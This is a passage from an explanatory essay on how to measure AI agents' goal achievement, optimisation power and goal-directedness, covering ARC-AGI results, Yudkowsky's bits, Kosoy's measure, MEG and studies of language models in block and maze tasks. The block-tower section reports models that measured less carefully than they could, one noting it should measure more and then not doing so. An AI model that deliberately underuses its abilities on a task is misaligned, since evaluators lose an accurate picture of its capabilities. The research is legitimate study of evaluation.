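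Human baselines stop being informative once AI systems are well past them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But an AI that halved the human count on every level would get the same 100% score as one that only matched it. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart.

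In the same report on GPT-6 Astra, the model's score depended heavily on what the evaluator counted as the agent. Its best score was 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The changes to the human baseline and the maximum raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

A human baseline shows how an agent compares with people, but people are much closer to perfect at some goals than at others. For example, matching a person at recognising faces is impressive, but even a pocket calculator can far surpass a person at long division.

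### Dividing by resources

Goertzel's proposal to divide an agent's achievement by the computing it uses is a way to compare agents with very different budgets. For a single goal, Goertzel's formula is

adjusted score = V · Σ η(Q)/Q

where V is the expected goal-achievement and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources.

The formula's bias towards agents that use few resources has no upper limit, because Q can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the resource is hours of work, the short-road courier scores 0.7 per hour on Goal 1 and the long-road courier scores 1/2 = 0.5 per hour. A third courier spends one minute handing the parcel to a passer-by, who delivers it 2% of the time. This courier scores 0.02 ÷ (1/60) = 1.2 per hour, which is higher than both.

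The formula also averages 1/Q rather than Q. An agent that uses 1 unit on half its runs and 100 units on the other half uses 50.5 units on average, but gets the same adjusted score as one that always uses about 2. Because V is a separate factor, the score doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds on its 1-unit runs or only on its 100-unit runs.

Dividing each score by the computing its goal takes does not put different goals on one scale. If one goal takes 1 unit of computing and another takes 1,000, a perfect score on the second adds only a thousandth as much to the total as a perfect score on the first, unless the evaluator gives the second goal more weight.

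The choice of resource can matter even more. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, but it estimates that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. A human is therefore about 19,000 times as efficient when measured by energy as when measured by pay. Small differences in cost can also reverse a ranking. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817 at one reasoning setting and 98.6% for $17,332 at another, so dividing score by cost ranks the lower score first. To compare ability, it is usually simpler to give all agents the same budget and see what they achieve.

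### Optimisation power

We can also ask how hard it would be to do as well by luck, instead of placing a result between two reference points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst, finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and converts that share into bits, the number of times the whole must be halved to reach it. If an agent gets the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is 1/4, or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

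If some outcomes are likelier than others, we use their probabilities under a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or acted at random:

bits(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

This gives the optimisation power of one outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) extends it to an action by averaging the bits over the outcomes the action might lead to.

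Suppose the default is the coin-tossing courier, which delivers in one hour with probability 0.35, in two hours with probability 0.5, and not at all with probability 0.15. On Goal 1, any delivery scores −log₂ 0.85 = 0.23 bits. On Goal 2, a two-hour delivery also scores 0.23 bits, but a one-hour delivery scores −log₂ 0.35 = 1.51 bits. A failure scores zero on both goals, because the default always does at least as well.

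| Policy | Expected bits on Goal 1 | Expected bits on Goal 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always short | 0.7 × 0.23 = 0.16 | 0.7 × 1.51 = 1.06 |
| Always long | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The scores stay the same if we multiply a goal function by a positive number or add a constant to it, because they depend only on how the function ranks outcomes. They also have a common unit, since a score of 2 bits always means that an outcome at least as good had a 1/4 chance of happening by default.

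### What bits leave out

The order doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. If Goal 2 gave 0.99 for a two-hour delivery instead of 0.6, the long road would be an excellent choice, but every number in the table would stay the same. Altair makes this criticism with an example of two agents whose outcomes are equally good and had the same chance of being beaten. If one agent could have done only slightly better and the other vastly better, both would still get the same number of bits.

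*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) raises a related difficulty for runs with many steps. An evaluator who knows only how the states rank can't add up their values over a run, and can only pick out the worst state, the median or some other quantile.

Altair has since argued that optimisation means moving up an order and doesn't require utilities. On this view, an agent needs a utility function to choose between gambles, but a process such as natural selection can optimise without one. That is a reasonable use of the word "optimisation", but it doesn't help an evaluator compare a 70% chance of a fast delivery with a guaranteed slow one, because the order alone doesn't determine which is better.

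An agent can also do worse than the default and still score above zero expected bits. Always taking the short road, for example, gets 0.16 bits on Goal 1, even though it delivers less often than the default. The default itself, the coin-tossing courier, averages 0.42 bits over the two goals, compared with 0.23 for always taking the long road. The default's score also depends on the number of possible results. An agent that does no better than the default can expect 0.5 bits on a pass/fail goal with an even chance of passing, but about 1.44 bits on a goal with a continuous range of results. An evaluator who compares bits across goals should at least subtract the default's own expected score on each goal.

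One fix is to rank actions instead of outcomes. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* presents optimisation power as the improbability of picking an action at least as good as the agent's. With two equally likely roads, the better road gets 1 bit and the worse road gets 0. Each courier gets 1 bit on one goal and 0 on the other, so they tie. This version never ranks a worse policy above a better one on the same goal, but it ignores how much better one policy is than another.

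### Which default?

If the default courier takes the short road 90% of the time instead of 50%, a one-hour delivery is less surprising and a failure is more likely. The averages over the two goals become 0.39 bits for always taking the short road and 0.45 bits for always taking the long road, which reverses the ranking. If the default courier stays at home, the parcel never arrives, so any delivery scores infinitely many bits and both couriers' averages are infinite.

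In 2012 Altair was already unsure how to describe a world without the agent. The agent's body might be missing, or present but inactive, and it isn't obvious what either would mean for evolution or a forest fire. A reader's comment on the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* quotes a passage that illustrates the problem with an example of Yudkowsky's. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, and you can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict any of the turns. To measure the friend's optimisation power, you need a default in which the friend turns at random. Your actual beliefs don't provide that default, because you expect your friend to get there whichever way the car turns. You therefore have to identify the agent and remove it from your model of the world before you can measure it.

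The optimisation power an action shows depends on the default it is compared with. Another reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first button is no harder, but it gets a huge number of bits if we count all conceivable worlds. If the default is someone who presses a button at random, it gets only 1 bit.

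People tend to use themselves as the default. Yudkowsky suggests that they give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He suggests this is partly why people see no progress in AI while machines are still worse than an ordinary person.

### Attempts to include the size of the difference

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure in bits that uses utilities but doesn't depend on their scale. One attempt subtracts the worst possible outcome's utility from every utility, then computes the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. On Goal 2, one-hour deliveries account for 0.35 of the default's expected utility of 0.65, a share of 0.54, so a one-hour delivery is worth −log₂(0.54) = 0.89 bits.

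The flaw is that adding an impossible disaster can change the score. Suppose we add an outcome in which the van explodes, with a value of −1,000 and a probability of zero. The score for a one-hour delivery rises from 0.89 to 1.51 bits, which is Yudkowsky's original figure, because all the real outcomes look almost equally good next to such a disaster. According to mattmacdermott, additions like this can instead make the measure as low as we like, because nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding the disaster, which was certain anyway. The formula doesn't do that, but the objection still stands, since an event that can't happen shouldn't affect the measure.

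Another attempt builds on John Wentworth's idea of turning a utility function u into a probability distribution, where outcome x has probability proportional to 2^u(x). Under an efficient code for this distribution, the description of an outcome gets one bit shorter for every unit of utility, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length. But these bits are just units of utility, so they still depend on the scale the evaluator chooses. On Goal 2, always taking the short road beats always taking the long road by 0.1 bits, but the lead becomes 10 bits if the evaluator marks the goal out of 100 instead of out of 1.

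Altair tentatively suggests dividing the rate at which expected utility changes by the size of expected utility. For an agent and a default, this means dividing the agent's lead over the default by the size of the default's score. The unit cancels out, but the result still depends on where zero is set. On Goal 2, the short-road courier gets 0.05/0.65 = 0.077, but adding 1 to every value lowers this to 0.05/1.65 = 0.030.

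### A proof that the scale stays open

*Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) identifies a common cause of these failures. It lists six conditions that a measure of optimisation should meet. The measure should vary continuously, and it should stay the same when we multiply utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them. It should be zero when the agent's expected utility equals the default's, and a higher expected utility should always give a higher measure. Finally, if an agent chooses at random between two policies, its measure should be the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of choosing each.

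They prove that every measure which meets all six conditions has the form

(agent's expected utility − default's expected utility) / c

where c is a positive number that can depend on the goal and the default, but not on the agent. The averaging condition means that the measure must be the expected value of some function of outcomes. Since a higher expected utility always gives a higher measure, this function ranks all gambles exactly as u does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it must then be u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The zero condition fixes the constant.

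The value of c must vary continuously and grow in proportion when we multiply u, but we are otherwise free to choose it. It could be the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes, or the gap between the default and the best attainable score, which gives the random-baseline formula. The choice of c also determines how much each goal counts in an average, so two evaluators can accept all six conditions and still disagree about which agent is better overall.

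mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel find this result disappointing because they were hoping for something like Claude Shannon's theory of information, and a rescaled expected utility offers little new insight. They add that a cleverer choice of c might still be interesting. For an evaluator who only wants to score agents, it is good news that the ordinary expected value meets all the conditions once it has a zero and a unit.

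Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, suggested giving up the averaging condition. Garrabrant's measure is the smallest change to the default distribution that would make its expected utility at least as high as the agent's. An agent that disturbs the world a great deal gets no credit for the unnecessary part. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

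D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/p′(x))

Here p is the default and p′ is the changed distribution. Suppose a goal has only two outcomes, success and failure, and the default succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time scores 0.21 bits, and one that succeeds 99% of the time scores 2.33 bits. An agent that always succeeds scores infinity, because p′ assigns zero probability to a failure that is possible under p. For an agent that does worse than the default, the score is minus the smallest change that would bring it up to the default's level. On Goal 1 in the parcel example, always taking the short road scores −0.10 bits and always taking the long road scores infinity. If delivery is certain on even one goal, the average over goals is infinite and so not much use.

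A reader of *Optimisation Measures* questions whether a measure of optimisation should always follow expected utility. For someone who wants money, an ordinary job may pay more than robbing a person at gunpoint, but getting away with the robbery may be harder, so the reader asks why the robbery should count as less optimisation. One reply is that we may only want to credit useful optimisation. The disagreement is about whether to measure how difficult a result is to achieve or how good it is, and a goal-specific score measures only how good it is.

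### Four averages for the same two couriers

The table averages each courier's results over Goals 1 and 2, weighting both equally. The numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Always short | Always long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Attainable range, if no courier can see the road | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attainable range, if some couriers can see the road | 0.30 | 0.70 |
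| Expected bits, with a coin-tossing default | 0.61 | 0.23 |

On raw scores, the long-road courier leads by 0.3 on Goal 1 and trails by 0.1 on Goal 2. Rescaling scores to the range attainable by couriers who can't see the road stretches both gaps to 1, so they cancel out. If the range also includes couriers who can see the road, the gap on Goal 2 shrinks to 0.22 while the gap on Goal 1 stays at 1. Expected bits favour the short road because a one-hour delivery is fairly rare by default and gets a lot of credit.

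None of these methods can determine how important the goals are. Weighting normalised scores equally treats going from the worst attainable score to the best as equally valuable on every goal, which would be wrong if one goal were to save a patient and the other to tidy the waiting room. A courier firm that knows how much late and lost parcels cost can score both goals in money and add the scores without normalising them.

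The choice of scale matters only when agents are better at different goals. If one courier scores higher on both goals, multiplying either goal's scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them can't reverse the ranking. Expected bits can still rank that courier lower. If a two-hour delivery is worth 0.99 on Goal 2, the long-road courier scores higher on both goals (1 against 0.7 and 0.99 against 0.7), but gets only 0.23 expected bits, against 0.61 for the short-road courier.

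## Does a high score at one goal show intelligence?

A weather vane scores almost 1 for pointing into the wind. A person who had to do this all day would score lower, because people get tired and look away. Nobody would conclude that the vane is more intelligent.

The vane can do only one thing, and this is the usual explanation for why its high score doesn't show intelligence. But a chess program can also do only one thing, and its chess seems to show at least some intelligence. So the vane's performance must lack something even at its own goal, and the score doesn't measure what is missing.

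### A perfect goal for any policy

Some people want to know which way the wind is blowing, but the objection gets stronger if goals needn't be useful to anyone. A courier that always takes the short road scores 0.7 on both parcel goals. If an evaluator adopts the goal "take the short road", which gives 1 to any run that starts on the short road and 0 to any other, the same courier scores 1.

Every policy scores perfectly at some goal. Let G be 1 if every action in the trajectory is one that the policy might have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. Every action the policy takes is one it might have taken, so it always scores 1. In the same way, a stone scores perfectly at staying where it is, and a program that prints random letters scores perfectly at printing letters.

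Beliefs can be contrived too. If a courier is convinced that the long road leads off a cliff, the short road is the best choice even for an ordinary goal. Every policy is the best possible for some combination of goal and beliefs, so we learn nothing about a policy by finding such a combination.

This is less of a problem when the evaluator chooses G before seeing the agent, because an arbitrary policy is unlikely to do well at a demanding goal. The danger is in choosing the goal afterwards, as people do when they watch an animal or a program and try to infer what it is trying to achieve.

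### Is the policy harder to describe than the goal?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works in agent foundations, proposed excluding contrived goals by comparing the complexity of a goal with that of the policy that pursues it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a policy that plays chess well is much harder to write down. A contrived goal isn't much simpler than its policy, because it has to contain a description of the policy.

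In Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ (a set of beliefs about the environment) such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

K(π′) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the rival policy. The definition covers all equally good policies, not just π, because an agent can do a simple thing in a complicated way. A courier who consults a list of a million random numbers to decide which shoe to tie first has a very complex policy, but a courier with a much simpler policy delivers just as many parcels.

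K(U) is the complexity of the goal. D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs, ζ, and a universal prior, ζ₀, like the one AIXI uses. It is meant to measure how peculiar the beliefs are. It also penalises dogmatism, because it becomes infinite if the agent completely rules out something the universal prior allows.

To calculate g, take the number of bits needed to describe the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent, then subtract the bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs. For example, if the policy takes 10,000 bits, the goal 500 and the beliefs 200, then g is 9,300.

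Now take a contrived goal that rewards the agent for doing exactly what π does. Describing this goal takes about as many bits as describing π, so K(U) ≈ K(π). Since π does at least as well as itself, the inequality has to hold when π′ is π, which gives

g ≤ K(π) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ) ≈ −D(ζ₀‖ζ) ≤ 0

For the contrived goal, g is therefore at most about zero. The same step shows that g can't be greater than K(π) for any goal. "Turn towards the wind" and "always take the short road" are very short policies, so a weather vane and a courier that follow them have very little goal-directed intelligence.

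A reader tested the proposal with a contrived reward that the agent receives only if it has so far done exactly what a given policy would do. Recovering the policy from this reward takes only a little extra code, so any way of shortening the reward's description also shortens the policy's. The reader asked how a policy could then be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that it couldn't for this reward but could for others, and only those others can give a policy a high g. Some policies have no goal that gives them a high g, and the definition counts them as unintelligent even though a contrived goal is always available.

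The source of the extra complexity is puzzling, because "Find the best policy for U and ζ" already describes a policy and is barely longer than the descriptions of U and ζ. Kosoy at first thought this made Kolmogorov complexity useless here, then noticed that the universal prior is uncomputable. If an agent's beliefs are uncomputable too, there may be no program that can follow the instruction.

That doesn't help with chess. A short program can in principle search through every possible game, so with simple beliefs about the opponent, perfect chess would earn almost nothing. Kosoy's other version of the measure replaces K with a complexity, C, that also charges for computing. It combines the length of a program that builds the agent's decision-making circuit, the time and memory for building it, and the time and memory for running it. Times enter as logarithms, so searching through all strings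 of n bits costs about as much as storing n bits. A policy that plays perfect chess at a reasonable speed can then earn a high g, because it needs either a vast search or a vast store of answers. (If U and ζ are fixed, this g is essentially optimisation power, with policies in place of outcomes.)

It follows from the definition that switching to a different reference computer changes g by at most a constant. Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed if, for some suitable U and ζ, no computable policy does as well. Such a policy can't be computable, because any computable policy does as well as itself.

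Other properties are conjectures. Kosoy expects that policies drawn at random from a simple distribution would rarely have a high g. Kosoy also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has a well-defined goal, meaning that if two goals both explain the policy, the best policy for one is nearly the best for the other. Kosoy later came to think that the formal statement of this conjecture was false, though another version might be true. It is also an open question how much computing it would take to calculate the version of g that penalizes the use of computing.

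The treatment of beliefs seems to leave a loophole. Suppose a prior gives 1/1,024 of its probability to the universal prior and the rest to a world that punishes any departure from a particular list of a million random actions. The divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) is at most 10 bits, however long the list is. If the utility function gives enough weight to the distant future, only policies that contain nearly all of the list do as well as blindly following it, so blindly following it gets a very high g. Swapping the two priors in the divergence would close this loophole, because the divergence would then grow with the length of the list, but it would no longer penalise dogmatic beliefs.

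### Does the goal predict the behaviour?

Another way to judge a proposed goal is to check whether it helps predict what the agent does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

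The main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then goes towards it 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time. The proposed goal gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

A mouse with this goal may still be bad at getting cheese. To work out what it would do, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take each average result that a mouse could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves it. Here, such a policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's utility and β measures how strongly the goal guides the mouse. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. If β is ln 2, e^(βu) is 2 for going towards the cheese and 1/2 for the other action, so the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

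We then choose the β that predicts the real mouse best, which here is ln 2. The quality of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Predicting at random scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the improvement over that score, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty and scores ln 1 = 0, so MEG is 0.69.

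| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Chance of getting it | MEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 1 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Never | 0 | 0.69 |

The table is symmetrical because β can be negative. A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, and the cheese is just as useful for predicting its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues defend this symmetry by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the symmetry can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random.

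MEG doesn't change if we add a constant to the utilities or multiply them by any number except zero. Doubling the utilities, for instance, halves the best β. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would give different results when the utilities were rescaled. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, the average logarithm would be −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would seem more interested in cheese only because the units had changed.

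MEG is never negative, and it can't exceed the sum of ln n over all the agent's decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between left and right and 6.9 for ten such choices, because a longer run can provide more evidence. If the agent can't affect the goal, MEG is zero.

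In one experiment, an agent had to cross a 4-by-10 grid without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it one square too far. MacDermott and colleagues started with a good policy and replaced between 10% and 90% of its actions with random ones. MEG fell towards zero as the actions became more random, both when they used the real goal and when they used a neural network to search for the goal over positions that best predicted the agent's actions.

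Another experiment made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and measured MEG for the best policy each time. MEG for the real goal fell as the target grew, because more policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the best policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal still predicted its behavior well, and MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high.

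MEG does not solve the problem of the weather vane. If we treat the vane as choosing one of eight directions whenever the wind changes, and it always chooses correctly, the goal predicts its choices perfectly and its MEG is the maximum of ln 8, or about 2.08 per choice. Kosoy's measure gives the vane a very low score because its task is too easy to describe. MEG has no term for how hard the task is, so a high MEG is better evidence that a system is goal-directed than that it is intelligent.

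Contrived goals need a separate safeguard, because a goal like "take the short road" perfectly predicts the courier who takes the short road. MacDermott and colleagues recommend using goals about outcomes rather than the agent's own actions. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative.

This safeguard fails when the action can be inferred from the outcome. In the parcel example, a delivery after two hours shows that the courier took the long road. A goal that gives 0 for a two-hour delivery and 1 for anything else is defined only in terms of outcomes, but it rewards the same choice as "take the short road".

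### Which goal was it?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start with a mouse in a grid with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. In another example, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

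MEG is zero in both cases. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy is the only model available, and it predicts no better than chance. But a zero here means that the situation provides no evidence about what the mouse wants, so a hungry mouse would also score zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the only piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or anything yellow, or it may want to stop another mouse from eating the cheese. All these goals predict the same run. More tests, such as offering the mouse a yellow ball, can separate some of them, but there is always a more detailed goal that the tests haven't distinguished. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

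This criticism largely doesn't apply to the goal-specific score, which can be calculated without attributing a goal to the mouse. An evaluator can report the average number of pieces of cheese the mouse collected without knowing why it collected them, but still has to decide what counts as cheese.

### Buying skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raises a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can make a system skilled at any fixed task by giving it enough prior knowledge or training data. The system may then perform very well at that task but be unable to handle anything new.

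The simplest example is a program that stores a table of situations and the right response to each. For a new situation, it looks up the most similar one in the table and gives the stored response. With enough entries, this program can master any video game for which the developers can generate unlimited data. Adding entries raises its score but never improves how it handles situations unlike those in the table.

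Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

We tend to overlook that a high score at one goal may not show intelligence, because in people skill usually is evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with other things. A chess program's skill may instead come from the intelligence of engineers who studied the game for years. Chollet argues that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

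Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks they didn't know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Suppose two couriers move to a city that neither knows, and both eventually deliver 90% of their parcels on time. If one needed ten days of practice and the other a thousand, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, even though their final scores are the same.

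This criticism applies directly to the goal-specific score. Chollet defines a program's skill as its average result over all possible runs of the test, which is the same as the expected value of a goal function.

This argument doesn't show that the score is wrong, though. Chollet accepts that performance at a task is a "perfectly appropriate" measure when doing that task is all we want from the system. Someone waiting for a parcel has no reason to care whether the courier learned the route in ten days or a thousand. The score measures competence at a goal in a particular environment, and it is useful even if we don't call that competence intelligence. But it would be a mistake to expect the courier to be as competent after the roads change.

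An evaluator who cares about learning can count deliveries from the first day in the city, which gives the ten-day courier the higher score. But this doesn't control for what the couriers knew beforehand, so a courier who grew up in the city would outscore both without learning anything.

Chollet and Kosoy disagree about whether a program deserves credit for stored answers. Suppose somebody computes the best move in every chess position and gives a program the table. Kosoy's measure depends only on the policy, so the program gets the same credit as one that works out the moves itself. Chollet would give the credit to whoever made the table. Which view is better depends on whether we want to know what the program can do or where its ability came from.

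### Ability and inclination

A low score is ambiguous too. The person who plays Pong badly out of boredom and the person who can't play it may get the same result. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these cases apart by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

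This resembles the rescaling that sets a random agent at 0 and the best possible agent at 1, except that 1 is now the best this particular agent could do. An agent with modest abilities can therefore score 1 by doing its best.

The researchers gave language models tasks with three to five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, which required measuring the likely candidates several times to find the two tallest.

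To find out what a model was able to do, the researchers gave it a separate test in which it only had to estimate the height of one block, and they recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding errors from that test to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully as it did in the separate test.

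Here is a made-up example of the formula. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulation predicts that a model using its full ability would average 17.25 cm, but its real towers average 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15)/(17.25 − 15) = 0.8. Compared with a perfect builder, it would score (16.8 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.72. Its towers are 0.7 cm shorter than a perfect builder's, 0.45 cm because it doesn't use its full ability and 0.25 cm because it lacks ability.

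Everitt and colleagues also asked models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the models knew the heights and only had to say which blocks should go in each tower. In another, they had to build the towers while one action in five went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. In a final version, they had to measure the blocks as well as build the towers. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

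No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any more.

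Ability and goal-directedness also did not always match. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than other models when they had to plan the towers first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task, yet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as they could. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model.

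Gemini 2.0 Flash built higher towers when told to "really go for it", and lower ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than the simulation predicted.

All eight models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the rankings. An important weakness is that it can detect slackness only if a model tries harder in the separate tests than in the full task. A model that was equally careless in both would score 1. A model may also lack the ability to see how the parts of a task fit together, which the separate tests don't measure. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though on three of the tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

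The models may also have skipped measurements as a compromise with other goals. Companies often train models to be brief and to finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

### Mistaken beliefs

A low score may also come from mistaken beliefs, which the score by itself can't reveal. Looking inside the agent might help.

It isn't easy to tell a neural network's goal from its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and these programs did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because very different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

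Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success with the activity inside a network as it runs. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate mazes ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, giving it a complete text map at every step. They then trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity just before it started to reason. The reconstruction got around 70% of the squares right. It showed roughly where the model and its target were, but was often wrong about walls.

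They then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been correct on the reconstructed map. So more than half of the mistakes are consistent with a model that was heading for the target but had an imprecise idea of where things were.

The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. The model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed map, and about 87% of them were among the best moves for the real maze. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is best, so some mistakes would match an inaccurate map by coincidence. Changing the internal activity at one layer, at the positions used to reconstruct the map, also had no effect on the model's moves. It is therefore unclear whether the model was using the information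 that the researchers found.

Some mistakes seem to have another cause. In one set of mazes, Arghal and colleagues included a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having, and that this association sometimes interfered with following its instructions.

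### Agents inside their environment

A score also depends on the agent's circumstances. A chess program plays better on a faster computer and can't play at all if the computer loses power. The usual division into agent and environment obscures this by placing the agent's computing outside the world, where nothing in the world can damage it.

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), removed the division. In their framework the environment itself runs the agent's program, and it can also change or destroy the program. The designer chooses only the program's initial contents, up to a maximum length. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a run whose record so far is h is

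V(h) = Σ μ(s | h) · [γₜ · u(hs) + V(hs)]

The sum covers every possible next state s of the part of the world the evaluator watches. The probability of s is μ(s | h), and hs is the record h with s added. The utility u lies between 0 and 1, and the discount weights γₜ add up to 1.

This is still the expected value of a function of the whole history, but the formula no longer includes the policy. Every probability now comes from the environment, and the agent affects the result only through the initial state.

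One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The designer fills in a small square of cells, and the rule determines how the grid changes from then on. The square contains a pattern called the heart, and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. A good design might have to detect and avoid gliders, which could require quite sophisticated behaviour.

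But a heart can also survive through luck. In the Game of Life, a block of four live cells never changes unless something hits it. A heart made of one such block, in a part of the grid that no glider reaches, lasts for ever and scores 1, the same as the cleverest possible design. An agent can also get a low score through bad luck. Orseau and Ring point out that if the environment contains the agent's code, then for every agent there is an environment that recognises that agent and gives it no reward, while rewarding all others. That agent's score of 0 would not be evidence of incompetence.

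An evaluator can test whether a score comes from the design or its circumstances by starting the same world several times with different contents in the square. If the four-cell block does as well as everything else, the circumstances explain the score. If gliders destroy the block but not a more elaborate design, the elaborate design's score is due to the design itself.

The comparison has to be between initial contents because the agent's pattern may drift out of the original square, or merge with its surroundings until there is no clear boundary between them. The maximum length is needed because a designer could otherwise fill the square with an endless list of prepared responses, which would be the most extreme case of getting skill from built-in knowledge.

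## How are scores on many goals combined into general intelligence?

The simplest way to combine scores is a weighted average. If Goal 1 has weight w and Goal 2 has weight 1 − w, the always-short courier averages 0.7 whatever w is, and the always-long courier averages

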